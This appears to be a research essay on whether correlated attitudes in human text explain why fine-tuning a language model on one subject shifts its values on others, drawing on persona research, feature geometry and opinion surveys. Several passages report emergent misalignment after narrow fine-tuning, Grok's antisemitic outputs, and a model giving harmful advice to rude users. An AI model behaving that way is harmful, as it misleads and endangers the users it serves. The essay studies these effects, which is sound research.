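# Do attitude bundles in human text explain why a model's values shift together?

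## The question and the terms it needs

Training a large language model on one subject can change what it writes about others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extra training on 200 dry, academic answers to economics questions. The model's answers about criminal justice and the environment shifted right when the economics answers leaned right, and left when they leaned left.

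Nothing in the training answers connected tax policy to prison sentences. One explanation is that the model had already learned the connection from human text. People's opinions come in bundles, the text they write reflects those bundles, and a model that has learned from this text cannot easily shift one opinion without shifting others. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, and Graham and colleagues write that the cause of the effect is still an open question. Testing the explanation requires some terms from machine learning and the study of public opinion.

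### Training a model and looking inside it

A language model begins with pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text one small piece at a time. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make later predictions slightly better. Predicting text well requires inferring what its author is like. The forum post *LLMs roleplay characters* gives the example of a half-finished moisturiser review whose writer used to have tight, flaky skin every morning. To finish it, a reader pictures a particular sort of person, and would picture someone else for a memo about moving a board meeting. A model that continues both fragments well has to track similar information about the author. This is usually called a persona, meaning a consistent set of traits, values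 and style that a model can attribute to a speaker and adopt when writing.

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It does little besides continue documents, so developers use post-training to make it answer requests as an assistant. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller set of examples, and it changes the model's weights. Narrow fine-tuning is limited to one subject or task. A joint value shift is a change in a model's stance on several subjects after narrow fine-tuning on one of them, as happened with GPT-4.1 above.

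Few-shot prompting steers a model's answers by putting a handful of examples in the prompt. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect ends when the examples are removed. This makes it a useful comparison with fine-tuning. If five economics answers in a prompt are enough to shift a model's views on crime, the association between the two was already in the model before anyone fine-tuned it.

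While a model processes text, each of its layers turns that text into long lists of numbers, the activations. Unlike the weights, these change with every input. One can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space along which some property, such as political lean, varies. The simplest recipe for finding one is subtraction. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, take responses that support a value and responses that oppose it, and compute

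direction = (mean activation on supporting responses) − (mean activation on opposing responses).

After doing this for two values, they can use cosine similarity to measure how closely the two directions align. It is 1 when the directions are identical, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they contain information about a given property. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), for instance, probes detected emotional content as well in base models as in post-trained versions, which suggests that the information came from pretraining. A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it.

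Steering tests whether a model uses a direction. Researchers add the direction to the model's activations while it writes and see how the output changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits, extracted from snapshots of a model early in pretraining, still steered the finished, post-trained model. One would expect this persistence if a model gets its bundles from human text, but it does not by itself show that the bundles exist.

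### What holds a bundle together

An attitude bundle is a set of attitudes that the same people tend to hold, whether or not one logically implies another. For example, an American who knows that a stranger wants strict gun control can make a fair guess about the stranger's views on abortion, the minimum wage and climate change.

Hedden's *The Rational Partisan* lists seven yes-or-no questions to which a down-the-line liberal answers yes throughout and a down-the-line conservative answers no. Seven such questions allow 128 sets of answers. For opinion to cluster, in Hedden's sense, the two uniform sets need only be more common than any particular mixed set, and people with mixed answers may still outnumber both camps combined. So a bundle can be real and still be a poor guide to most individuals. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964)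 called the tightness of a bundle constraint, and defined it as how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. He distinguished this from dynamic constraint, which is how far a change in one attitude causes changes in others. Because fine-tuning changes an attitude, dynamic constraint is the closer human parallel.

Some bundles hold together by logic. In Converse's example, nobody can consistently believe that government spending should rise, that revenue should fall and that the budget balance should improve. But people who don't notice such an inconsistency can still hold the conflicting views. Converse reported that American adults at the time who favoured expanding welfare services tended to be more insistent on cutting taxes.

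Other bundles rest on shared reasons. A person can support publicly funded health care and oppose publicly funded schooling without contradiction, but, as Hedden points out, a view about one naturally bears on the other. Someone who thinks the state should pay for basic services has a reason to support both.

It is hard to find a consideration about guns that bears on abortion, or the reverse, and philosophers call such questions orthogonal. Hedden defines the term more exactly. Beliefs A and B are orthogonal when P(A | B) = P(A), meaning that learning B doesn't change the probability of A. This counts only evidence that bears directly on each question, not evidence about who believes what. Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, holds that many of the issues dividing the two American political camps are orthogonal. Hedden considers the obvious principles that might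 connect these issues and finds them inadequate. For example, a preference for small government fits poorly with banning abortion, and religious belief has little to do with climate change. However, he grants that the issues are orthogonal partly for the sake of argument, and the claim remains open to dispute.

If reasons do not connect these attitudes, social association must. *Epistemic Factionalization* (2020) models agents who investigate several propositions and share their evidence, but tend to mistrust evidence from agents whose beliefs differ from their own. This mistrust alone is enough to produce factions with highly correlated beliefs about several subjects. Converse described a more ordinary mechanism, in which a few people work out a combination of ideas, it spreads as a package, and most people who adopt it learn which ideas go together without learning why. The ideas in a package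 can later separate and form new combinations. The American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of small-town Republicans by Converse's day, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

How we interpret experiments on models depends heavily on why attitudes are bundled. Suppose training on right-leaning economics makes a model argue against environmental regulation. The model could have picked up scepticism of government intervention from the training answers and applied it to regulation, without learning which people hold which views. A shift in its views on criminal justice would be harder to explain this way. The best tests of the bundle explanation are therefore attitudes linked only because the same people tend to hold them, since a model has little other reason to shift them together.

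### A chain of five links

Spelled out, the explanation makes five claims, each of which needs the ones before it.

1. Attitudes covary in people: a view on one subject predicts views on others.
2. Text carries the covariance, in a form that a learner could pick up.
3. The model stores it during pretraining.
4. Narrow fine-tuning moves the model along the stored pattern, instead of changing its answers on the trained subject alone.
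5. The resulting shifts match the human pattern, so that attitudes which go together in people move together in the model.

The explanation can fail at any step. People's attitudes may be too weakly correlated to explain much. Text may lose the pattern, since someone writing about taxes rarely discusses prisons in the same piece, or it may exaggerate the pattern if the people who write most about politics are also the most partisan. A model might also learn which attitudes go together in other people without this affecting its own answers.

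There is evidence that the third and fourth links are connected. Liu and colleagues trained copies of four open models, from the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families, on one value at a time, and measured how far training on each of 49 values changed the models' adherence to 66 values. They then tried to predict these changes from the models as they were before this training. Similarity between the values' written descriptions was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between representations built from the model's activations did much better, at 0.45 for the best methods. (The ceiling was about 0.89, because training on value A may affect B more than training on B affects A, and a similarity score is the same in both directions.) So a model's activations before training partly predict how training will change its values. The experiment was not designed to test whether the similarities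 in those activations came from correlated attitudes in human text.

The last link clearly failed in one study. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) expected a model trained to favour coastal teams to become more liberal and one trained to favour Southern teams to become more conservative. Both models moved well away from the original model's political answers, but they usually ended up close to each other, with no clear lean.

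*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on survey answers about one topic brought its answers closer to people's on nearly every other topic. The paper offers correlated attitudes as an explanation, for instance between views of AI companies and views of other technology. That may be right, but a model could also improve across topics by learning how people's survey answers are generally spread, without learning which opinions go together. To tell these explanations apart, we need to look at which topics move and in what direction, so the fifth link requires a match with the human pattern and not just a broad effect.

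### Where the idea comes from

Two pieces of writing put the idea into roughly its present form. One is the AI researcher Guive Assadi's essay *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, written some time after July 2025. It starts from an oddity in how Claude, Anthropic's assistant, describes its tastes. The specific answers vary when the question is repeated, but they mostly suggest the same kind of person. Assadi's table of them includes Miles Davis, *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a Subaru Outback and, for dream cities, San Francisco, Kyoto and Amsterdam. Sometimes Claude also invents a biography, including a Japanese wife. Assadi says that Claude plays an idealised liberal knowledge worker from Berkeley, and he thinks it unlikely that anyone at Anthropic set out to train it to do so.

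His explanation is that human society is full of correlations between "intrinsically unrelated traits, experiences, and preferences". For example, political views predict, with some accuracy, whether a person prefers Starbucks to Dunkin' Donuts. So if fine-tuning data uses the phrase "human flourishing", the model learns the stated aim and also picks up the milieu in which people use that phrase rather than "the progress of civilization". This explanation follows the first four links of the chain, but with tastes and life histories in place of values.

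Assadi also claims that a model with little information about a character falls back on crude stereotype. When he gave a model a 300-word description of a character from a story he was writing and mentioned that she was half French, the character brought up wine and cheese in her first reply. The model played her well when the prompt contained the whole story. If fine-tuning works similarly, a small, narrow dataset should produce tighter bundles than those found in actual people, and any match with the human pattern would be more in direction than in size.

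The evidence in the essay is thin. Most of it is anecdotal, and the two experiments, the role-play test and one about xAI's chatbot Grok, involve only prompting. In July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic messages. Assadi gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 part of Grok's published instructions, along with dialogues based on replies to Elon Musk's public request for politically incorrect facts. The model gave similar answers about Hitler. A reader objected that the stand-in names "Grak" and "XYZAI" could have led the model to parody Grok. The result still appeared with neutral names, though it took more tries. Neither experiment changed the model's weights, so they are evidence about what the model had already learned, but they leave open what fine-tuning does with it. Assadi also doesn't measure how strongly any of the human traits correlate.

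The other source is *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic. They credit the view to earlier writers, going back to 2022. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine what users see. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so training a model to give answer y to request x should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

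Marks and colleagues apply this to emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can appear after narrow fine-tuning on harmful or flawed examples such as insecure code. They write that bad code is linked to a wish to harm people because "a person who does one is more likely to do the other". They also note that the broad harm disappears when the training requests ask for insecure code. The code is essentially the same, but writing it on request no longer suggests that the writer is malicious. This result is hard to explain if training merely strengthens associations between topics, since the topics have not changed.

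Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, the shorter version of the account for general readers, acknowledges that the account may be incomplete. It leaves open whether post-training also gives a model goals that belong to no persona, and whether the account will still hold as post-training continues to grow longer and more intensive, as it did during 2025.

The bundle explanation has a further gap. The claim that a person who does one thing is more likely to do the other is an empirical claim about people, or perhaps about people as text portrays them, including film villains, and Marks and colleagues do not measure it. The persona selection model is broader in this respect, because it could still be true if a model's characters owed more to fiction than to the opinions of any real public, while the bundle explanation could not. It is also easier to fit to a result after the fact, because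 with some ingenuity one can usually imagine a character who would do both things the model has just done. Surveys of people allow a stricter test, since they fix in advance which attitudes should move together.

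## How correlated attitudes in text could make a model's values move together

Correlated attitudes in text could make a model's values move together in two ways. In speaker inference, the model infers what sort of person would give its training answers, then answers other questions as that person would. In shared geometry, the model represents correlated attitudes along overlapping directions in its activations, so training that shifts one also shifts the others, regardless of which speaker the model is portraying. Simple arithmetic gives the expected size of the shift under each mechanism. The bundle explanation can therefore be tested on the size of shifts as well as their direction, since attitudes that correlate weakly in people should shift together only weakly in a model.

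### Speaker inference

A toy example shows why a model that only predicts text would keep track of authors. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagines an encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even though they contradict each other in places. The articles don't state their author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network to predict them.

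When the network wrote its own articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the rest only with an O-type, close to the equal thirds in the training data. A simple probe on the network's internal state at the fifth word of an article identified the author's type 98% of the time. The network also used this information, because when Andreas set its starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. Real authors don't write lists of propositions, as Andreas acknowledges, and their beliefs are much less uniform. But the network learned to represent authors without any labels, because the author's type was the best predictor of what came next.

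Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, describe the general version of this idea, the latent posterior model. The model's prediction is an average over possible sources of the text, each weighted by how likely it is given the context so far:

P(next word | context) = Σₖ P(k | context) × P(next word | k, context)

Each k is a possible source, here a kind of speaker. The formula is exact only for an idealised model with unlimited data, unlimited capacity and perfect training, and only if the training text came from first drawing a source and then drawing text from it. For a commercial chatbot, it is at best an approximation.

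The formula describes what a prompt does, while fine-tuning changes the model's weights. One can connect the two by supposing that the model holds an adjustable score for each kind of speaker, and that these scores set the probabilities P(k). Ordinary gradient training on an answer then changes the score of speaker k in proportion to

P(k | answer) − P(k).

So training raises the score of any speaker who is more likely after the answer than before it, and Bayesian inference would move the score in the same direction. Unlike Bayesian inference, training keeps shifting the scores when it is repeated on the same answers, even though they provide no new evidence. Real models don't contain a neat list of speakers, but the calculation shows how ordinary fine-tuning could amount to inferring who is speaking.

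How far should that conclusion move the speaker's other opinions? Measure each attitude in standard deviations from the public's average, with positive numbers on the right, and write it as

yᵢ = λz + eᵢ

where z is a leaning that all the attitudes share, λ is how strongly each attitude depends on it, and eᵢ is everything else that affects attitude i. If z has variance 1 and eᵢ has variance 1 − λ², each attitude also has variance 1. Two attitudes whose remainders are unrelated then correlate at λ². An answer of y₁ on one issue predicts a leaning of λy₁, and that leaning predicts λ times as much on another issue:

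predicted y₂ = λ × λy₁ = λ²y₁

This is the best straight-line prediction, and it is exact if attitudes follow a normal distribution. If issues in different domains correlate at 0.25, then λ is 0.5. One answer at +1 then predicts a leaning of +0.5 and an answer of +0.25 on an issue in another domain.

A fine-tuning set contains many answers, but they usually come from one domain, and such answers share more than a general leaning. Someone's views on tariffs and income tax both reflect their views on economics, which may have little to do with crime. Let answers within the domain correlate at r, and let each correlate at c with an issue outside it. The average of n answers has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r)/n and a covariance of c with the outside issue. If all n answers are at +1, the prediction for that issue is the covariance divided by the variance:

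predicted shift = cn / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten answers, c = 0.25 and r = 0.6, this is 2.5/6.4, or 0.39. Adding more answers raises the prediction very little, because it cannot exceed c/r, which is 0.42. Even the best possible estimate of the speaker's economic views would only partly predict their other views.

The model might also have learned stronger correlations than those in the public. If it has learned correlations of 0.5 across domains and 0.72 within them, the same ten answers predict a shift of 0.67.

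| Answers at +1, all from one domain | Shift elsewhere if c = 0.25, r = 0.6 | Shift elsewhere if c = 0.5, r = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Ceiling | 0.42 | 0.69 |

These figures apply to a shift measured on the same scale as the training answers. If economics training moves a model one unit on economics and 0.6 units on crime, correlations of 0.25 and 0.6 are not enough to explain the shift on crime. Adding answers from new domains should also increase the shift much more than adding answers from the same domain. Ten answers from ten different domains, all correlated at 0.25, would predict a shift of 0.77 on an eleventh domain, about twice the shift predicted by ten answers about economics.

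The table also implies that five examples in a few-shot prompt should produce nearly 90% of the shift that 200 produce, but the evidence only partly supports this. Graham and colleagues put five of their economics answers in a prompt for GPT-4.1 and compared the result with fine-tuning on the full set. Prompting recovered most of the shift on new economics questions. On other subjects, it usually moved the model in the same direction but by much less, and the right-leaning examples recovered little of the shift on most of them. They call this gap amplification.

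One could repair this explanation by assuming that GPT-4.1 starts with a settled assistant persona, whereas the formula starts from a random member of the public. Five examples in a prompt may look like instructions for a single task, while four passes over 200 answers could change the persona itself. This extra assumption is plausible, but we couldn't work out from the survey correlations how large the gap should be.

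Experiments with fiction raise a different problem, because writing a story about a man who rambles about bees is hardly evidence that the writer does the same. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), each training example was a request for a story followed by the assistant's story, and all the characters were human. GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, still took on the characters' habits. In one experiment, 100 of the 6,000 stories featured a helpful character who slips harmful advice into the conversation after an insult. GPT-4.1 then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and never did so with polite ones.

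Characters who resembled the assistant influenced the models more. When a helpful character and a dismissive one had different odd habits, the assistant mostly picked up the helpful character's. Characters with ties to Yale or Cambridge also influenced it more than otherwise identical ones with ties to places like the University of Northern Iowa, though the stories didn't emphasize the affiliation. According to the paper, influence from purely human characters may conflict with the persona selection model, which treats a training example as evidence about whoever produced it. Resemblance between the character and the assistant seems to explain the influence, and that is easier to picture as overlap inside the model than as a conclusion about who is speaking.

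### Shared geometry

A language model must represent far more properties of text, called features, than its activations have dimensions. Representing more features than dimensions is called superposition. In three dimensions, only three feature directions can all be at right angles to each other, so a fourth must overlap with at least one of them. When two features overlap, the presence of one produces some signal for the other, which is called interference.

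Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference can be useful when features are correlated, whereas earlier work mostly treated it as noise that a network should minimise and filter out. They trained autoencoders, small networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text, and the network compressed this record into far fewer numbers, sometimes only 200.

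The network gives each word i a direction wᵢ in the compressed space. Let fᵢ be 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The network's reconstruction is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the word's own signal, which depends on the length of its direction, wᵢ. The sum is the interference from every other word present, each contributing in proportion to the overlap ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ between its direction and wᵢ. The last term, bᵢ, is a fixed offset. It is usually negative, and ReLU turns any negative total into zero, so a little interference doesn't register as a word.

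For example, when "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the network reconstructs it at about 0.2, far short of the correct value of 1. Adding "December" raises that value because its direction overlaps with that of "Christmas". Interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained "Christmas". In passages with similar context but no "Christmas", the negative offset kept the network from falsely reconstructing the word.

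Developers commonly train networks with weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours storing only the main patterns of co-occurrence over keeping every word distinct by filtering. Keeping 10,000 words distinct by filtering requires a direction of roughly unit length for each, so the squared weights add up to about 10,000. A network with 1,000 dimensions that stores only the main patterns needs a total of about 1,000. In the experiments, words with related meanings formed clear clusters when the compressed space had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but reappeared when training included weight decay.

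Now put attitudes in place of words. Suppose a model reads its stance on taxes by projecting its activation h onto a direction w_T, and its stance on prisons by projecting onto w_P. Fine-tuning on taxes adds a push of size α along w_T. The readout for prisons then changes from ⟨w_P, h⟩ to

⟨w_P, h + αw_T⟩ = ⟨w_P, h⟩ + α⟨w_P, w_T⟩.

If both directions have length 1, the stance on taxes moves by α and the stance on prisons moves by α times the cosine similarity between the directions. With a similarity of 0.25, a shift of 1 on taxes shifts the stance on prisons by 0.25. If the directions were at right angles, the stance on prisons would not move.

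Suppose the ten trained attitudes have directions of length 1 that overlap with each other by 0.6 and with the direction of an outside attitude by 0.25. The smallest change to the activation that moves all ten readouts by exactly 1 adds 1/6.4 of each direction. This moves the outside readout by 10 × 0.25/6.4 = 0.39, the same shift that speaker inference gave. If a model's overlaps match the correlations between people's attitudes, we cannot tell from the size of a shift which of the two mechanisms produced it.

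Prieto and colleagues' findings may not apply to a language model's values. They studied small autoencoders trained on word counts and a two-layer transformer that had to recall which words it had already seen. None of these networks had attitudes, and nobody fine-tuned them to see what else would change. "December" and "Christmas" also appear in the same passage, whereas an author's views on taxes and prisons often do not. And overlap doesn't always come from co-occurrence. In another of their experiments, a network learned the relative positions of American cities from pairs in which no two cities were correlated. Its activations still contained a good map of the country, because the task required coordinates. So two value directions might align because the model uses them for similar purposes, regardless of how correlated the attitudes are in human text.

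Work on political stance suggests that real models contain something like the split between z and e. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned left-leaning and right-leaning versions of a model on one topic at a time and looked for the neurons whose activity differed most between the two versions. It labelled neurons that stood out for every topic "general" and those that stood out for only one "topic-specific". To prevent unwanted spread, it proposes freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning. A shared set of political neurons would explain how a stance spreads between topics, but human opinion is only one possible source of that shared set.

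### Rival explanations

A model's values on two issues might shift together because the issues are close in meaning, or because a view on one implies a view on the other. For example, distrust of government intervention affects views on both taxes and environmental regulation. If these links are the only cause, values on issues without such links should not shift together. Where people's attitudes are logically inconsistent, as with the Americans in Converse's surveys who wanted both more welfare services and lower taxes, the model's values should shift in the direction logic implies.

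Training can also shift a model's answers because a word has two senses. Graham and colleagues asked their versions of GPT-4.1 about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. The original model chose right over left 45% of the time, compared with 49% after right-leaning economics training and 36% after left-leaning training. Choices between east and west did not change. People who favour free markets are unlikely to turn right more often, so at least this shift probably comes from the two senses of "right" and "left".

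Another possible explanation, from research on emergent misalignment, is that a model learns a general axis from good to bad more easily than a rule limited to the training subject. If so, very different harmful datasets should change a model in much the same way. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* supports this, reporting that training on different narrow harmful tasks changed the weights in similar directions and that blends of the resulting models were still harmful. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a narrower solution, but found no strong run that was better aligned overall with a similar or lower training loss.

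*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against a single good-bad axis. The study tested eight open models on eight kinds of bad behaviour after training on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways, though some of that variety may come from the models and not the data. A good-bad axis also explains little when the training data has no moral content. For example, training on right-leaning and left-leaning economics answers should not push a model in opposite directions along the axis, unless the model represents one side as bad.

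The model shifted in opposite directions after fine-tuning on left-leaning and right-leaning economics answers, which counts against the simpler explanation that fine-tuning only erodes safety training. If that were all that happened, the stance of the training data should hardly matter, and any narrow dataset should move the model back towards how it behaved before safety training. Graham and colleagues argue that the model has acquired an identity, not lost its safeguards.

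Their results for extreme views are more mixed. They gave GPT-4.1 leading questions meant to draw out hard-right and hard-left opinions, and a judge model scored the answers for extremity from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.09 on the hard-right questions and 0.11 on the hard-left ones. Training on right-leaning economics raised these scores to 0.28 and 0.31, so its answers became more extreme in both directions. A right-wing attitude bundle cannot account for the hard-left answers, but weaker safeguards could. The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was also widest for outputs that safety training would normally suppress.

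Weaker safeguards are hard to distinguish from a new habit of voicing opinions. Assistants usually hedge on political questions. Training on answers that take a position may teach a model to take positions generally, which would reveal leanings it already had. If so, datasets with opposite stances should move the model in the same direction, and it should take sides more often on every subject.

Two results partly fit this pattern. A balanced set of economics answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Graham and colleagues attribute this to right-coded implications that remain in balanced economics. In the sports experiment, models trained to favour coastal teams and models trained to favour Southern teams ended up with similar politics. Terry suggests that some of that change may be noise, because the fine-tuned models often contradicted themselves or dodged the question.

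Finally, the coupling could come from post-training. The people and models that write and rate an assistant's training examples have attitude bundles, and a developer who rewards several values together may link those values. If post-training is the source, the coupling should be weak in the base model and differ between assistants built on the same base model. Zhang and colleagues found that activations from before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards, whether the activations came from the pretrained or the post-trained model. So at least for emergent misalignment, some of the pattern seems to predate post-training.

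### Observations that would tell them apart

Domingues and colleagues note that the main accounts of emergent misalignment make competing predictions, but each rests on different data, models and training methods, so existing results are hard to compare. A fair test would train copies of the same model on the same questions and vary only whether the answers are left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced.

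Suppose right-leaning training moves a model by −0.20 on crime (negative means rightward) and left-leaning training moves it by +0.10. Half the difference, 0.15, is the effect of the stance. The average, −0.05, is the shift common to both kinds of training. Lost safeguards and a new tendency to state opinions should mostly affect the average, while attitude bundles and overlapping meaning should affect the difference.

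The versions also need to match in length and tone. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost at once, but most of that effect came from a difference in response length. With lengths equalised, the models could again switch between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

To separate the effect of attitude bundles from that of similar meaning, a test needs some pairs of issues that are unrelated in content but strongly correlated in surveys, and others that are close in content but barely correlated. If bundles explain the shifts, training a model on one issue should move its position on the other more when their survey correlation is higher, even among pairs that are equally close in meaning. Running the same training on the base model would show whether post-training created the link between the issues.

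One could separate speaker inference from shared geometry by keeping the right-leaning economics answers but changing the requests, so that the user asks for the conservative case for a classroom debate. The answers would then reveal almost nothing about the speaker's own views. If speaker inference caused the shift on crime, that shift should mostly disappear, as broadly harmful behavior did when users asked for insecure code. If the shift came from a push along overlapping directions, much of it should remain, because the model would still be learning to produce the same text.

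None of these tests would show that the coupling came from human text. To test that, researchers would have to change the text, for example by pretraining two copies of a model on documents that differ only in which attitudes go together. Authors who favour low taxes would also favour long prison sentences in one set of documents and short ones in the other. Researchers would then fine-tune both copies in the same way to favour low taxes. If the bundle explanation is right, the copies' views on sentencing should move in opposite directions.

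## How tightly attitudes are bundled in surveys of people

The size of a joint value shift should depend on how strongly issues in the trained domain correlate with each other and with issues in other domains. Surveys of people provide estimates of both. In the United States, the correlation between any two answers is usually low. It rises considerably when researchers average many answers, and it has long been higher among politicians than among voters. The bundles also differ between countries and decades. A model that got its bundles from people ought to reproduce those differences, so checking for them is a harder test than checking whether right-wing views generally go together.

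### Candidates and voters in 1958

Converse compared 1958 candidates for the US Congress with a national sample of the electorate from the same year. Both groups answered questions about domestic policy (employment, education, housing and job discrimination) and foreign policy (economic aid, military commitments and isolationism). He measured constraint with a coefficient that runs from −1 to 1, like an ordinary correlation, but the two are not interchangeable. The averages below ignore the coefficients' signs.

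| Average coefficient | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between domestic and foreign issues | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between issues and party | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The public's views within a single domain were less tightly bundled than the candidates' views across domains. Converse expected the same contrast between the public and any group interested in politics, such as newspaper editors.

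Some correlations even had opposite signs among candidates and the public. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education tended to favour an active role abroad (0.35), while members of the public who favoured it tended slightly to oppose one (−0.17). Someone who learned about American opinion only from politicians and editors would have been wrong about how these two views were related among most voters. A language model may be in a similar position, since people who follow politics closely probably write most of the text about it. So a test has to specify whose correlations the model should match.

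Converse thought that logic explained little of the constraint he found, psychology rather more, and social life the most. He used "psychological constraint" to mean that a few broad principles, such as belief in the survival of the fittest, hold many specific views together. He called these principles "crowning postures". The specific views seem to follow from the principle to people who accept it, but the combination can surprise outsiders. The Shakers, for example, prized technology, and their inventions included a prototype of the washing machine. This might surprise a visitor who knew the Amish, another plain-dressing sect that had withdrawn from the world, but one that rejected technology.

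Converse traces social constraint to two sources. First, people in the same position in society share interests and information, so two of their views may correlate only because both depend on that position. Second, ideas come in ready-made packages, which most people adopt without learning why the parts belong together. For example, he expected that most Americans had absorbed the idea that communists are atheists, but doubted that more than a quarter would even try to explain the connection.

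In the 1950s, few people knew which political attitudes usually go together, let alone why. When Converse and his colleagues interviewed a national sample in 1956, only 2.5% relied on an abstract scale such as liberal to conservative to judge parties and candidates. Another 9% mentioned such a scale without relying on it much. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man against the rich, but he also felt strongly that private business should handle electric power and housing. Converse thought he would have answered differently if the question had mentioned what good Socialists believe. A language model has read far more than this man had about which positions go with which labels, so its attitudes could easily be more tightly bundled than those of the people it imitates.

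Later research also supports a social explanation. Groenendyk and colleagues (2022) argue that constraint comes at least partly from people wanting to conform to group norms. An experiment by Coppock and Green (2022) suggests that people may be more likely to chide political elites for inconsistent positions. They also found no dynamic constraint in their elite sample, so changing one view in a tight bundle may not change the others.

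### Three ways to measure constraint

The simplest measure of bundling is the average correlation between pairs of survey answers. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, calculated it for 47 issues using data from 1972 to 2004 from the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of surveys. They coded every answer on a scale from liberal to conservative and sorted the issues into four domains: economic, civil rights, moral, and security and foreign policy. The average correlation was 0.15 across all pairs, 0.23 for pairs within a domain, and 0.12 for pairs from different domains.

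A correlation of 0.15 is weak. If two yes-or-no questions each split the public in half and the answers have a correlation of r, the chance that a person takes the same side on both is (1 + r)/2. At 0.15 that is 57.5%, compared with 50% if the answers were unrelated. Even the candidates' figure of 0.53 on domestic issues would give only about 76%, if we treat it as an ordinary correlation.

A second measure asks how much of the variation in all the answers a single underlying dimension can account for. Statisticians estimate this with factor analysis or related methods. If k questions all correlate with each other at r, the share for the first dimension (strictly, the first principal component) is

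(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

When r is 0.15, the first factor explains 23.5% of the variance for ten questions and 17% for 47. Even with ten unrelated questions, it would explain 10%. We can therefore infer little about constraint from a first factor that explains a quarter of the variance unless we know how many questions went into it. Converse thought a factor analysis of the public's 1958 answers was pointless because the correlations already showed almost no organisation.

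Unlike those two measures, belief networks show which attitudes belong to which bundle. DellaPosta (2020), in *Pluralistic Collapse*, treated each survey question as a point and joined pairs of questions with lines, weighted by the size of their correlation. A program then looked for clusters by simulating a walker who follows lines at random, since such a walker tends to get stuck among questions that correlate strongly with each other. Two publics with the same average correlation can have quite different networks. One might have many small clusters, so that people who disagree about taxes may still agree about religion, while the other might have most views in one or two large clusters.

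The network is the most informative of the three for predicting what a model will do, because it gives a separate prediction for every pair of issues. It is also the hardest to estimate well, because most pairs of questions rarely appear in the same survey.

### What averaging does to the correlations

Critics of Converse's conclusions have long argued that poor questions make people look less consistent than they are. The political scientist Christopher Achen made this case in 1975. A respondent with a settled view may misread a vague question or choose almost at random between "agree" and "strongly agree", and this noise lowers the correlation between answers:

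observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2)

Reliability is the share of variation in answers that does not come from random error. If both questions have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.24 between them appears as 0.12.

Averaging many questions cancels much of the noise in people's answers. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged many questions about one broad area, such as moral issues or the government's role in the economy. People's preferences then looked well structured. With enough questions, they were nearly as stable as party identification and nearly as good at explaining votes for president.

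If questions correlate at r within each of two domains and at c across them, averages of k questions from each domain correlate at kc / (1 + (k − 1)r). This is the same expression as for the expected shift from fine-tuning on k answers.

With Baldassarri and Gelman's correlations of 0.23 within domains and 0.12 across them for single questions, the correlation across domains rises to 0.31 for averages of five questions and 0.39 for averages of ten. It approaches 0.52 as the number of questions grows. The same public can look almost unconstrained or moderately constrained, depending on how many questions go into each score. Baldassarri and Gelman also found in their own data that averaging more questions increased the constraint between domains.

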